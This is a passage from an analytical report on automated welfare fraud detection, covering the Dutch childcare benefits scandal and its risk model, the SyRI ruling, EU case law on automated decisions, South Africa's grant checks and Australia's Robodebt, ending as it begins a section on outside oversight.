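The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, also read the law as all or nothing. Suppose childcare costs 12,500 euros a year and the benefit covers 96% of it, or 12,000 euros. The mother owes the other 500 but can prove only 300 of it. The office could demand all 12,000 euros back, whereas a proportionate reading would cover 96% of the 12,300 euros in proven costs and have her repay 192 euros.

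Enforcement became harsher from 2011, and harsher still in 2013 after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits. The tax authority set up a fraud team, known as CAF, and introduced a risk model. It also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), this requirement encouraged officials to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

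### The 2013 risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran the model every month to score new claims and changes to existing ones before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. Developers had built the model by comparing past claims that officials had judged correct with others they had judged incorrect, so a claim scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Each claim's risk score was the sum of its points on several dozen weighted factors, and the software kept adjusting the weights.

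The factors changed from year to year. The official list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* includes the distance between home and the childcare provider, the number of times the parent had moved, and the number of people registered at the address.

The office approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, who decided whether the parent was entitled to the money. They could also label a claim fraudulent, but nobody told them why it had scored highly. The model was built to predict which claims were incorrect, not which were fraudulent. Since a missing signature was enough to make a claim incorrect, the model presumably learned to flag parents who struggled with paperwork as well as those who cheated.

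One of the factors was whether a person was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens scored higher. When Amnesty International raised this in 2021, the government replied that considering citizenship didn't mean it had used nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty said this argument had no merit, and it was right, because sorting people into Dutch and non-Dutch is sorting by nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike.

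The government later made a better argument in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The junior finance minister, Aukje de Vries, accepted that foreigners had been more likely to face a review, but wrote that lacking Dutch nationality could never get a claim selected by itself. People in the selected group differed from other recipients on many factors, so changing one answer probably wouldn't have taken them out of the top group.

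That may be true of most of them, but probably not of those near the threshold. Suppose the office reviews claims with 100 points or more, and not being Dutch adds eight. The office would review a foreign mother with 104 points but pay an otherwise identical Dutch mother, who has 96, without a review.

De Vries also disclosed that a second factor was linked to nationality. The model used the age of a person's citizen service number, which was meant, according to the office's own documentation, to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Removing the citizenship question would therefore have left the model with a fairly good proxy for citizenship.

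The people selected were disproportionately single, poor and foreign. Selected childcare claimants had an average household income of about 21,000 euros, compared with 70,000 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients.

### One family's claim, from score to debt

Public accounts of affected families rarely include a risk score, so showing the whole process requires an invented case. The mother from the earlier calculation is single and has a low income. In December she reports a change in her childcare hours, which triggers a risk score. Her claim is one of the roughly 325 childcare claims that the office selects in an average month.

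Amnesty International says that selection immediately suspended payments. But according to a later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the office withheld the money if the claim was new but kept paying the old amount if the parent had only reported a change. Our mother therefore still gets her usual benefit. A parent claiming for the first time would have to pay the full childcare bill while she waited.

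An official asks a parent for her childcare contract and proof of payment. She sends the contract but not all the bank statements. The office could send a reminder, but the study's sample of childcare claims suggests it often didn't. The comparison group consists of parents the office checked because they received large amounts.

| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
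| Claims examined | 600 | 600 |
| Evidence requested | 448 | 499 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Reminder sent | 71 | 14 |

Without a reminder, the office went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. About two thirds of the parents in the model group who hadn't sent everything got no second chance, and neither did more than nine in ten of those in the other group. (The researchers picked claims with a range of outcomes, so these shares don't describe every claim the model selected.)

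The official decides that the mother has not proved she paid 200 euros of her own contribution, stops the benefit and demands back the 12,000 euros paid for the year. Recovering money an agency has already paid is called a clawback. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, because the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions.

She would have to repay 500 euros a month to clear the 12,000 euros in two years. But the official has labelled her a fraudster. If a parent with that label owed more than 3,000 euros or had received more than 10,000 in a year, the office automatically presumed intent or gross negligence, and nobody checked whether she had meant to cheat. The office used the 3,000-euro threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. Parents above it couldn't pay in instalments, so she has to repay everything at once.

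A large debt was very poor evidence of intent because, under the all-or-nothing reading, its size depended on how much childcare a family used and how little the parents earned. It could follow from a small mistake, such as the 192-euro one made by the mother in our example.

Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, a couple from Nijverdal, had to repay tens of thousands of euros after officials wrongly labelled them fraudsters. In 2023 a court ruled that the state had acted unlawfully. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination has linked the parents' and children's psychological problems to the affair. Their lawyer says this is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case. The family is still seeking compensation for its actual losses.

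### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

The fraud model selected about 26,000 childcare claims, including some that officials then approved, and about 67,000 rent benefit claims. The number of childcare claims is a different count from the roughly 26,000 parents whom a fraud algorithm is often said to have wrongly accused.

About 80,000 people made all these claims. By early 2024, the redress agency had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the childcare scandal. It had compensated 44,000 parents by mid-2026, so the model had selected perhaps one in eight of those parents. The share could be closer to a quarter if many of the 44,000 weren't really victims, as recent reporting suggests. Either way, the office probably noticed most victims in some other way.

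Staff also used the scores elsewhere. De Vries disclosed in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that a screening team added them to its assessments of possible fraud and could pass them to the CAF investigators. The consultancy PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint investigations with other agencies hadn't directly led to benefits being cut or stopped. This finding makes a large hidden effect less likely but doesn't rule one out.

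Officials don't seem to have treated people the model selected more harshly than others. They phoned people or their childcare providers and landlords in 140 of the 1,200 cases the model selected, and in 83 of 1,200 cases in the comparison groups. But the finding shows only that the office was about as strict with everyone it checked. The rent benefit comparison group also turned out to be unsuitable. Staff from the benefits office reviewed the files themselves, although two outside professors checked their work.

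Between 60% and 70% of the model's selections ended with a lower benefit or none. This high rate doesn't show how many parents had received too much, because the office could stop a parent's entire benefit over a missing document.

It helps to separate the model from the other things that harmed parents.

| Part | What it did | Did it need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The law, as officials and courts read it | Turned a small error into full repayment | No |
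| The risk model | Directed checks towards poor, single and foreign parents | |
| Selection by hand | Put whole nationalities or groups of families under suspicion | No |
| The fraud blacklist | Kept suspicions on file and spread them | No |
| The 3,000-euro rule | Presumed intent and barred instalments | No |

Selection by hand could be cruder than selection by the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, though the alert concerned at most one in 40 of them. Staff also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

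The blacklist was a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, in which staff across the tax authority recorded possible signs of fraud. It eventually covered about 270,000 people, many of whom never knew they were in it.

Without the model, the office would have checked a different mix of parents but still demanded everything back from those with a missing receipt. If it had kept the model but interpreted the law proportionately, the mother in our example would have repaid 192 euros. So the algorithm wasn't the main cause. Even Amnesty International calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. The strongest objection to the model is that it directed a harsh rule at the people least able to bear it. The model would have been discriminatory even under a more lenient law.

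### Three faults in the wider system

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analyses the scandal using system safety, an approach engineers normally reserve for aircraft or chemical plants. System safety studies how parts that may each seem reasonable can do harm in combination. The paper identifies three mechanisms.

Nobody coordinated control of the tax authority's central database of risk signals. Several divisions could add or change a signal, each following its own standards. A caseworker who opened a file couldn't tell who had recorded the suspicion, who had altered it or whether anyone had acted on it.

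A monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence created a feedback loop in the risk models. They flagged any signal about a person on the list and sent it to a caseworker, and until 2019 the tax authority used data from the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

As at DUO, people who faced more checks were likely to have more faults on record. If every check has a one in five chance of finding a fault in the paperwork, a parent on the list who faces one check a year for five years has a 67% chance of at least one recorded fault. An equally careful parent who faces only one check in those five years has a 20% chance.

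The last mechanism was a misread checkbox. Officials ticked a box called "1x1" by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. The tick meant someone still had to assess the case. But staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it marked proven fraud, so they refused these people a personal payment plan.

Enbergs and colleagues' analysis is short, relies heavily on PwC's investigation, and doesn't estimate how many parents each mechanism affected. The checkbox is still a useful example, because a clearer label alone, such as "not yet assessed", would have prevented the harm it caused. But correcting all three faults would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place, and parents would still have owed far too much.

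### Why the checks failed

Caseworkers were the first people who could have stopped the harm, because they had the files and could phone a parent or send a reminder. But until the end of 2019 the office applied the law strictly, and caseworkers could stop and reclaim a benefit if a parent hadn't paid a small part of her contribution. The scandal happened even though an official reviewed every claim the model selected and could depart from its score. In practice, reviewers followed the strict contribution rule that caused the harm.

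The office's own lawyers knew by March 2017 at the latest that it had wronged families. One of them, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo about the CAF team's decision in 2014 to stop benefits for families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate them. She could only advise, and her managers set the memo aside. It became public in 2020. Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for redress.

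The national ombudsman reached a similar view in August 2017, in a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 of these families. The ombudsman can investigate and publish but can't overturn a decision or order a payment. The government didn't compensate the families until an advisory committee backed them in November 2019. Other public bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

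Unlike the ombudsman, the data protection authority could compel answers and impose fines, but it acted late. The Eindhoven agency discovered in 2016 that the tax office kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. Nextens reports that the agency complained, as did a nursery in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin. The data protection authority began its investigation in April 2019. An internal Ministerie van Financiën memo, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, records that the tax office was slow to answer questions sent that July, and that the authority then demanded a reply by 20 September.

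The data protection authority's report, published in July 2020, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already stopped running the model, and permanently abandoned it that month because it didn't comply with data protection law. The data protection authority imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros in December 2021. According to Computable, the tax authority should have deleted the data on Dutch people's second nationalities in January 2014. An inspector who looked for those data in February 2014 could have caught the violation years earlier.

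The courts had the most direct power, because a judge could annul a clawback. The highest court for these cases is a division of the Council of State. The Council's advisers had asked for a hardship clause before the law passed, but for years its judges accepted the all-or-nothing reading, which left no room for hardship. They dropped that reading in October 2019, although the law hadn't changed, which suggests that they could have done so sooner. Few parents got as far as a court. The model's 93,000 selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals.

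Journalists had no formal power, but they did as much as anyone to expose the scandal. RTL Nieuws and Trouw brought it to national attention from 2018 and investigated officials' use of nationality. However, the 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that earlier coverage, along with pressure from MPs, had helped drive the tough fraud policy. Fraud by foreign gangs was an easier story to tell than a mother losing her benefits over a missing receipt, and parents had little chance of being believed while officials called them fraudsters.

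Parliament could change the law, demand documents and dismiss ministers. It had passed the law without a hardship clause and then pressed for tougher enforcement. A few MPs, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later kept asking questions, but the government routinely withheld papers, saying they contained officials' personal opinions on policy.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in 2020 and concluded that December that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The political consequences were limited, because an election was due two months later and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister afterwards.

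Parliament still didn't have the full facts. The government released the model's documentation only in November 2021, with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). In December it told MPs that the office hadn't used the model in connection with CAF investigations. De Vries had to correct this in April 2022.

A second inquiry held 40 public hearings on how the scandal could have happened. Its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames all three branches of government. It finds that the courts knew how devastating the policies were and ignored the consequences. It also finds that budget cuts led agencies to rely on "business cases", in which recovered benefits gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

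The inquiry committee warned that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. The warning was credible, since DUO had stopped using its own discriminatory rule only the year before. Among other changes, the committee wanted a larger budget for the data protection authority and a highest administrative court that was separate from the Council of State.

These checks failed for different reasons, so a single new watchdog wouldn't have fixed them all. Palmen and the ombudsman understood the problem in 2017 but couldn't order anyone to act. The judges could have acted but thought the law didn't let them. The data protection authority had the power to act and a good case, but it didn't start until six years after the model came into use. Parents would have been much better off if someone with Palmen's knowledge had also had the power to suspend the clawbacks while a court or minister looked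 into them.

### Redress and its own errors

In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it had wrongly accused. It expected several thousand victims, but more than 68,000 people came forward. The budget is now approaching 12 billion euros, and thousands of objections are still open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget works out to about 270,000 euros for each of the 44,000 compensated parents, though it presumably also covers payments to children and the cost of running the scheme.

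Money for further losses, such as damage to health, is arriving slowly. One route is a foundation that settles about 300 claims a month. It would have to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October 2026 Palmen told MPs that a year's delay would cost about 200 million euros. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that MPs from several parties were losing patience with her and asking for concrete steps, such as settling the simpler cases first.

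More than 2,000 children from affected families went into care. The cabinet plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and will reassess some of their files, starting with a limited number, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). About 300 of the children recently asked parliament for a reassessment. They still don't know exactly why the authorities removed them from their homes, and Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen, says her university has been ready to investigate for years (quoted in EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026)).

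The cause of the child protection measures isn't obvious. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had generally led to more of these measures. Because that finding is an average, debt could still have been decisive for some families, but only the individual files can show that.

Some mistakes in the redress scheme also favoured parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven closely involved people and internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents hadn't been victims. The government had recognised these parents as victims because they said the office had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the office's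 records showed that it had sent many of them such letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate.

Officials had warned about this from the beginning. NRC's sources say that senior officials and politicians blocked the use of the records because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The 20,000 payments, at 30,000 euros each, come to at least 600 million euros, and they delayed help for parents who really were victims.

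The ministry didn't explicitly deny the findings. It said it had chosen to believe parents because it assumed at the start that the letter records were incomplete. It also said nobody could reliably determine the number without reassessing every file. The cabinet doesn't plan to reclaim the money or work out how much it wrongly paid, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). These parents can still apply for further damages.

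Believing parents was reasonable in 2020, after the state had spent years disbelieving them. It became harder to defend once officials knew they could check what parents said against the records. The ministry has a point about individual cases, since a parent who got the letter might still have lost 12,000 euros over a missing receipt. NRC's figure is therefore strong evidence of a large error but not an exact count.

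The payments are still disputed. In July 2026 a court found that, based on what is now known, a family that had received nearly 700,000 euros was not a victim, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026). That September the MP Simon Ceulemans called for an immediate end to compensation paid without a prior check, in the *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie* (2026).

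The cabinet is right not to reclaim the money, because the state itself awarded it and many parents will have spent it. But the cabinet could learn roughly how many payments were wrong without reopening 44,000 files. A random sample of 400 would give the share to within about five percentage points, and the ministry could promise in advance that no parent in the sample would have to repay anything.

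## Giving people notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Few people objected to the Dutch tax authority's decisions, perhaps partly because it refused to explain them. A parent who doesn't know which receipt is missing has little to put in an objection.

A person whom a system flags needs several things, roughly in this order:

| What the person needs | Main cost to the agency | Sign that it exists only on paper |
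|---|---|---|
| To know that the agency used a system | A paragraph in a letter it sends anyway | The only notice is on a website or in an official gazette |
| To see her data and the main reasons | Software that records why it flagged each claim | Every letter gives the same reason |
| To correct errors | Staff time, and contact with the office that holds the wrong record | The error returns with next month's data |
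| To keep her payments while the case is open | Overpayments it may never recover | Payments stop before the deadline for replying |
| To reach an official who can change the result | Trained staff with enough time per case | Phone staff can only read out what is on their screens |
| To appeal to someone independent | Running a tribunal, and losing some cases | The tribunal sees only what the software saw |

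To see how notice, reasons and appeals work in practice, an inspector can follow 50 flagged claims from beginning to end, phone the helpline, and try to correct a wrong figure. This is more useful than reading the agency's written policy, which won't reveal much.

Agencies resist the fourth item most, because continuing to pay people during a check looks expensive. In the earlier example, an office flags 10,000 claims and 2,000 turn out to be wrong. If a check takes six weeks and each wrong claim is too high by £50 a week, paying everyone in the meantime costs an extra £600,000. If the office later recovers half of that, it loses £300,000, or £37.50 for each of the 8,000 correctly paid households that keep their income. The checks themselves cost £3 million. A short pause is easier to defend when an official has evidence that a new claimant is using a stolen identity, because the office could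 not recover that money.

### A letter the claimant can answer

The care worker's employer in the first section reported two months' wages in one file. If the benefits office writes that it selected her claim "following data analysis", she has nothing to dispute. A useful letter would say that a computer picked her claim for a check, mainly because the tax authority's record shows wages of £2,800 for March and she declared £1,400. It would also say that the computer wouldn't have picked the claim if the figures had matched, and ask whether her employer might have reported late. She could then probably settle the matter with one phone call.

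European data protection law requires something close to this for automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that rating, and it said the answer was a trade secret.

In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that such a customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may also be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it.

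An explanation can be clear and still be false. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, although its real assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. An inspector can test for this by taking a sample of letters, changing the fact stated as the main reason in each one, and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the stated reason was wrong.

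The right covers only automated decisions, and EU countries can pass laws that restrict it for purposes including social security. An agency therefore needs a law that permits it to withhold its reasons, and an internal policy is not enough.

Correcting the error can be harder than explaining it. The benefits office can change its record of the care worker's wages, but the tax authority still has the wrong figure and may send it again. The office should send the correction to the tax authority and mark the figure as disputed so that no other team acts on it in the meantime.

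### SyRI, a model that even the judges couldn't see

SyRI, short for "System Risk Indication", let Dutch agencies pool up to 17 categories of personal data and search them for signs of fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how an information bureau replaced people's names with codes, compared their data with a risk model, and restored the identities in suspicious cases. The bureau then sent these cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them again using a method that is still secret.

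Anyone the ministry considered worth investigating became the subject of a risk report, which could stay in a register for two years. The police and prosecutors could ask to be told about the report. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell residents that it had processed their data or written a report about them.

Six organisations and two writers sued the state, and Alston supported them in a letter to the court. The state refused to reveal the risk model even to the judges, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but the Hague District Court (2020) said it couldn't assess this description because the state had given it no information to check it against.

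The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because outsiders couldn't see or check how the system worked. The judges found it hard to see how a person could defend herself against a risk report. Ministry staff checked for false positives by hand, but that didn't satisfy the judges because the way staff made the final selection was also secret. The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed each project beforehand to decide whether it needed so much data.

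The SyRI ruling was much narrower than a ban on risk scoring, though people often cite it as one. The court accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion, and that using risk profiles isn't unlawful in itself. It didn't decide whether SyRI made automated decisions in the legal sense. It also refused to order the state to disclose the models or to destroy the data.

The government didn't appeal, and it gave up SyRI, which apparently had never found much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that a court might approve a similar system if the state were more open about it. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* is gloomier, because the government went on to propose a law allowing agencies and companies to share even more data, and parliament passed a version of it in 2024. But "hollow" seems too strong, since the court set a usable standard. A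 state that keeps its risk model secret has to provide other safeguards to make up for it, and the government hadn't done that with SyRI.

### What an agency can reasonably hide

The Dutch state's worry about evasion had some basis. If a points list gives three points for changing bank accounts twice in a year, fraudsters who find out will keep the same account. But the argument for secrecy doesn't work for facts that people can't change, such as their age. It also fails where disclosure would make people follow the rules. A claimant who learns that the office compares declared wages with tax records will probably declare her wages, which is what the office wants. The Dutch government itself published a few examples of what might count as suspicious, including owning several garages and vehicles.

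An agency should therefore justify secrecy one detail at a time, and specify whom it is hiding that detail from. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Detail | Show the flagged person? | Show the public? | Show a court or auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the agency uses a system, and why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The kinds of data it uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates and results by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
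| Her own data and the main reasons for the flag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact weights and threshold | Usually not | No | Yes |
| The name of an informant | Usually not | No | Yes, if the case depends on it |

Fraud teams will dispute the fourth row. If every flagged person learns the main reasons, a gang could file 100 test claims and work out the weights from the replies. This is a real risk for online advances, where fraudsters can file claims in bulk, so the office could give its reasons for those after the check instead of before it. But the risk is a weak justification for withholding reasons from a family that has received the same benefit for six years.

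Courts and auditors don't pose this risk, because they can examine a model in private. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The ruling concerned business secrets, not fraud detection, but the same procedure would have met most of the Dutch state's concerns about SyRI. Britain's DWP has already let a monitoring body inspect its confidential criteria for advances.

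Agencies can also test whether publishing risk factors helps cheats. Suppose an office publishes one factor, and a year later it no longer finds any fraud using that factor. If random checks turn up as much fraud as before, the cheats have probably adapted, and the office has evidence for keeping the next factor secret. If random checks turn up less, publishing the factor may have deterred people.

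### When a score counts as a decision

Agencies often say that their model only advises and that an official decides. Whether this is true matters a lot in EU law, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but all of them require safeguards.

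The German credit agency SCHUFA used this defence after a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score, arguing that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The EU court disagreed in December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

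That case was about companies and contracts, so applying it to a benefits office takes some inference, but the logic carries over fairly well. If officials suspend nearly every claim that a model flags, the flag is in effect the decision. The effect on the person also has to be serious, and the Hague court had already found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected the person even if no investigation followed. An agency whose flags lead to suspended payments should assume that the GDPR's limits apply, while one that only sends offers of debt advice probably needn't.

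Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is likewise whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

An inspector can measure much of this. Suppose officials decide whether to suspend a claim after a flag, and later checks show that only 20% of the flagged claims were wrong. If the officials suspended 95% of all the flagged claims, their review added almost nothing. The inspector can also check workload, since a reviewer with 70 cases in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each. The form may also discourage disagreement with the model if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature.

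None of these signs is conclusive, because reviewers will rarely overrule a very good model. A better test is to include some cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. They can only catch an error if they have information the model lacked, as Allegheny's call screeners did from reading the allegation. The inspector should also ask what reviewers are allowed to consider, since the Dutch officials who could depart from the childcare risk score still applied the all-or-nothing rule.

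### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income. People can apply only online. Software looks for each applicant in government databases and checks their bank account every month, and it refuses the grant if more than 624 rand has come in. The system uses fixed rules, so it has no risk score to explain, but it can easily be wrong about someone.

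Suppose a woman receives 700 rand from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's son. The bank check counts the money as income, and the woman loses that month's grant. The databases also cause errors because they can list people as employed or studying long after they have stopped. Both sides in the court case accepted that the databases were unreliable.

She could appeal online within 90 days. But the regulations barred any evidence she hadn't included in her application, and the form had no place for extra information, so she couldn't submit the receipt for the shoes. An appeal tribunal that has only the information the software used has little reason to reach a different decision. The government's lawyers conceded that this process was too narrow.

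The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala found for them on nearly every point. He ordered the government to accept in-person applications and new evidence on appeal, and ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He declared the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional. He also concluded that the government was using these barriers to save money, since it had budgeted for 10.5 million people but estimated that more than 18.3 million qualified.

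Striking down both checks is a drastic remedy because it leaves the agency relying mostly on what applicants declare. The claimants had proposed a milder order for the bank checks. It would have given the agency six months to tell the court how it would fix the faults, and required it to ignore the bank results until the court was satisfied. That might have been better, since a bank check that could recognise a one-off gift would still be useful.

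Critics also blame automation for losses caused by rule changes. In April 2022, the government lowered the income limit for a social grant from 595 rand to 350, and many people lost the grant as a result. Twala's judgment records that approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process.

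The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the judges hadn't ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is holding back its plan for permanent income support until the court rules. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends this kind of order, so the monthly bank checks continue.

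According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the claimants said at the hearing that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. No court has confirmed these figures. The government's lawyer admitted that outdated databases wrongly excluded some people, and pointed to appeals as the remedy. A 99% failure rate would be reasonable if nearly all the refusals were right, but if even one in ten of the people who appealed had a good case, a working process would overturn about ten of every 100 refusals appealed.

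GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the same lawyer's warning that replacing the automated process with a human one would cause "administrative paralysis". The warning is reasonable if officials had to process all of the roughly 15 million people on the system. But they could leave approvals to the software and review only disputed refusals, which would be a substantial expense for a government short of money but wouldn't cause paralysis. About 8.5 million people receive the grant, which leaves 6.5 million who don't. If one in 20 of those appealed in a given month and an official spent 20 minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 108,000 hours, or roughly 720 full-time staff.

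### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used the automated Robodebt scheme to demand money back from people who had received benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software recalculated the benefit using the averaging rule from the first section. That rule is simple arithmetic and needs no trained model.

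We can now finish that section's example, in which someone earned 26,000 dollars in a year but was out of work for 13 of its 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. (The real rules were a little more complicated.)

| Each fortnight out of work | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
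| Benefit due | 550 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Benefit paid | 550 dollars | 550 dollars |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 dollars | 450 dollars |

The apparent debt comes to $5,850 over 13 fortnights, or $6,435 with the 10% recovery fee the agency often added. The person owes none of it. Averaging is reliable only when someone earns about the same every fortnight, and people who move in and out of casual work rarely do.

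Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a mismatch would usually look into it and might ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. A letter told people to go online and confirm or correct their annual income. If they didn't reply, or confirmed a correct annual figure without realising how the agency would use it, the software could produce a debt. To disprove it, they had to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from employers that had closed. Early letters didn't include the phone number of the team that handled these cases. By removing most of the human work, the agency went from about 20,000 such cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

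The scheme was also illegal. Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average doesn't show that. Government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency accepted the result for the people in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the agency didn't appeal, no higher court had to consider the question. Other claimants couldn't use the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level.

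The government ended the practice only after it was challenged in the Federal Court. Victoria Legal Aid brought the case for Deanna Amato, a local government employee who had lost her tax refund to a Robodebt claim. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. It had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay 112 million dollars to settle a class action, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

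A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. She found that the proposal put to cabinet left out the legal advice. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

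Holmes recommended that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to review, agencies should explain in plain language how they automate decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. These reforms are sensible, but a clear route to review wouldn't have been enough by itself. Some people did get a review from Carney and won. An agency that loses on a point of law should either appeal in public or reopen every case in which it used the same method. An inspector can check this by listing the appeals an agency has lost, looking for reasons that recur, and asking what the agency did about everyone who never appealed.

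## Setting up outside oversight with the power to stop a system

An appeal usually corrects only one person's case, as Terry Carney's rulings on Robodebt did. Stopping a whole system requires someone outside the agency who knows how the system performs and has the power to order the agency to switch it off. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the people who understood the problem mostly lacked that power.

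### Six tasks, in order

| Task | Who does it | Access or powers needed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before purchase | The agency, with a reviewer from outside the project | The draft contract, sample data, and a hearing for people the system would score | The project team writes it after signing the contract |
| Public register entry | The agency, with spot checks by another body | Power to demand missing facts | Blank or outdated fields |
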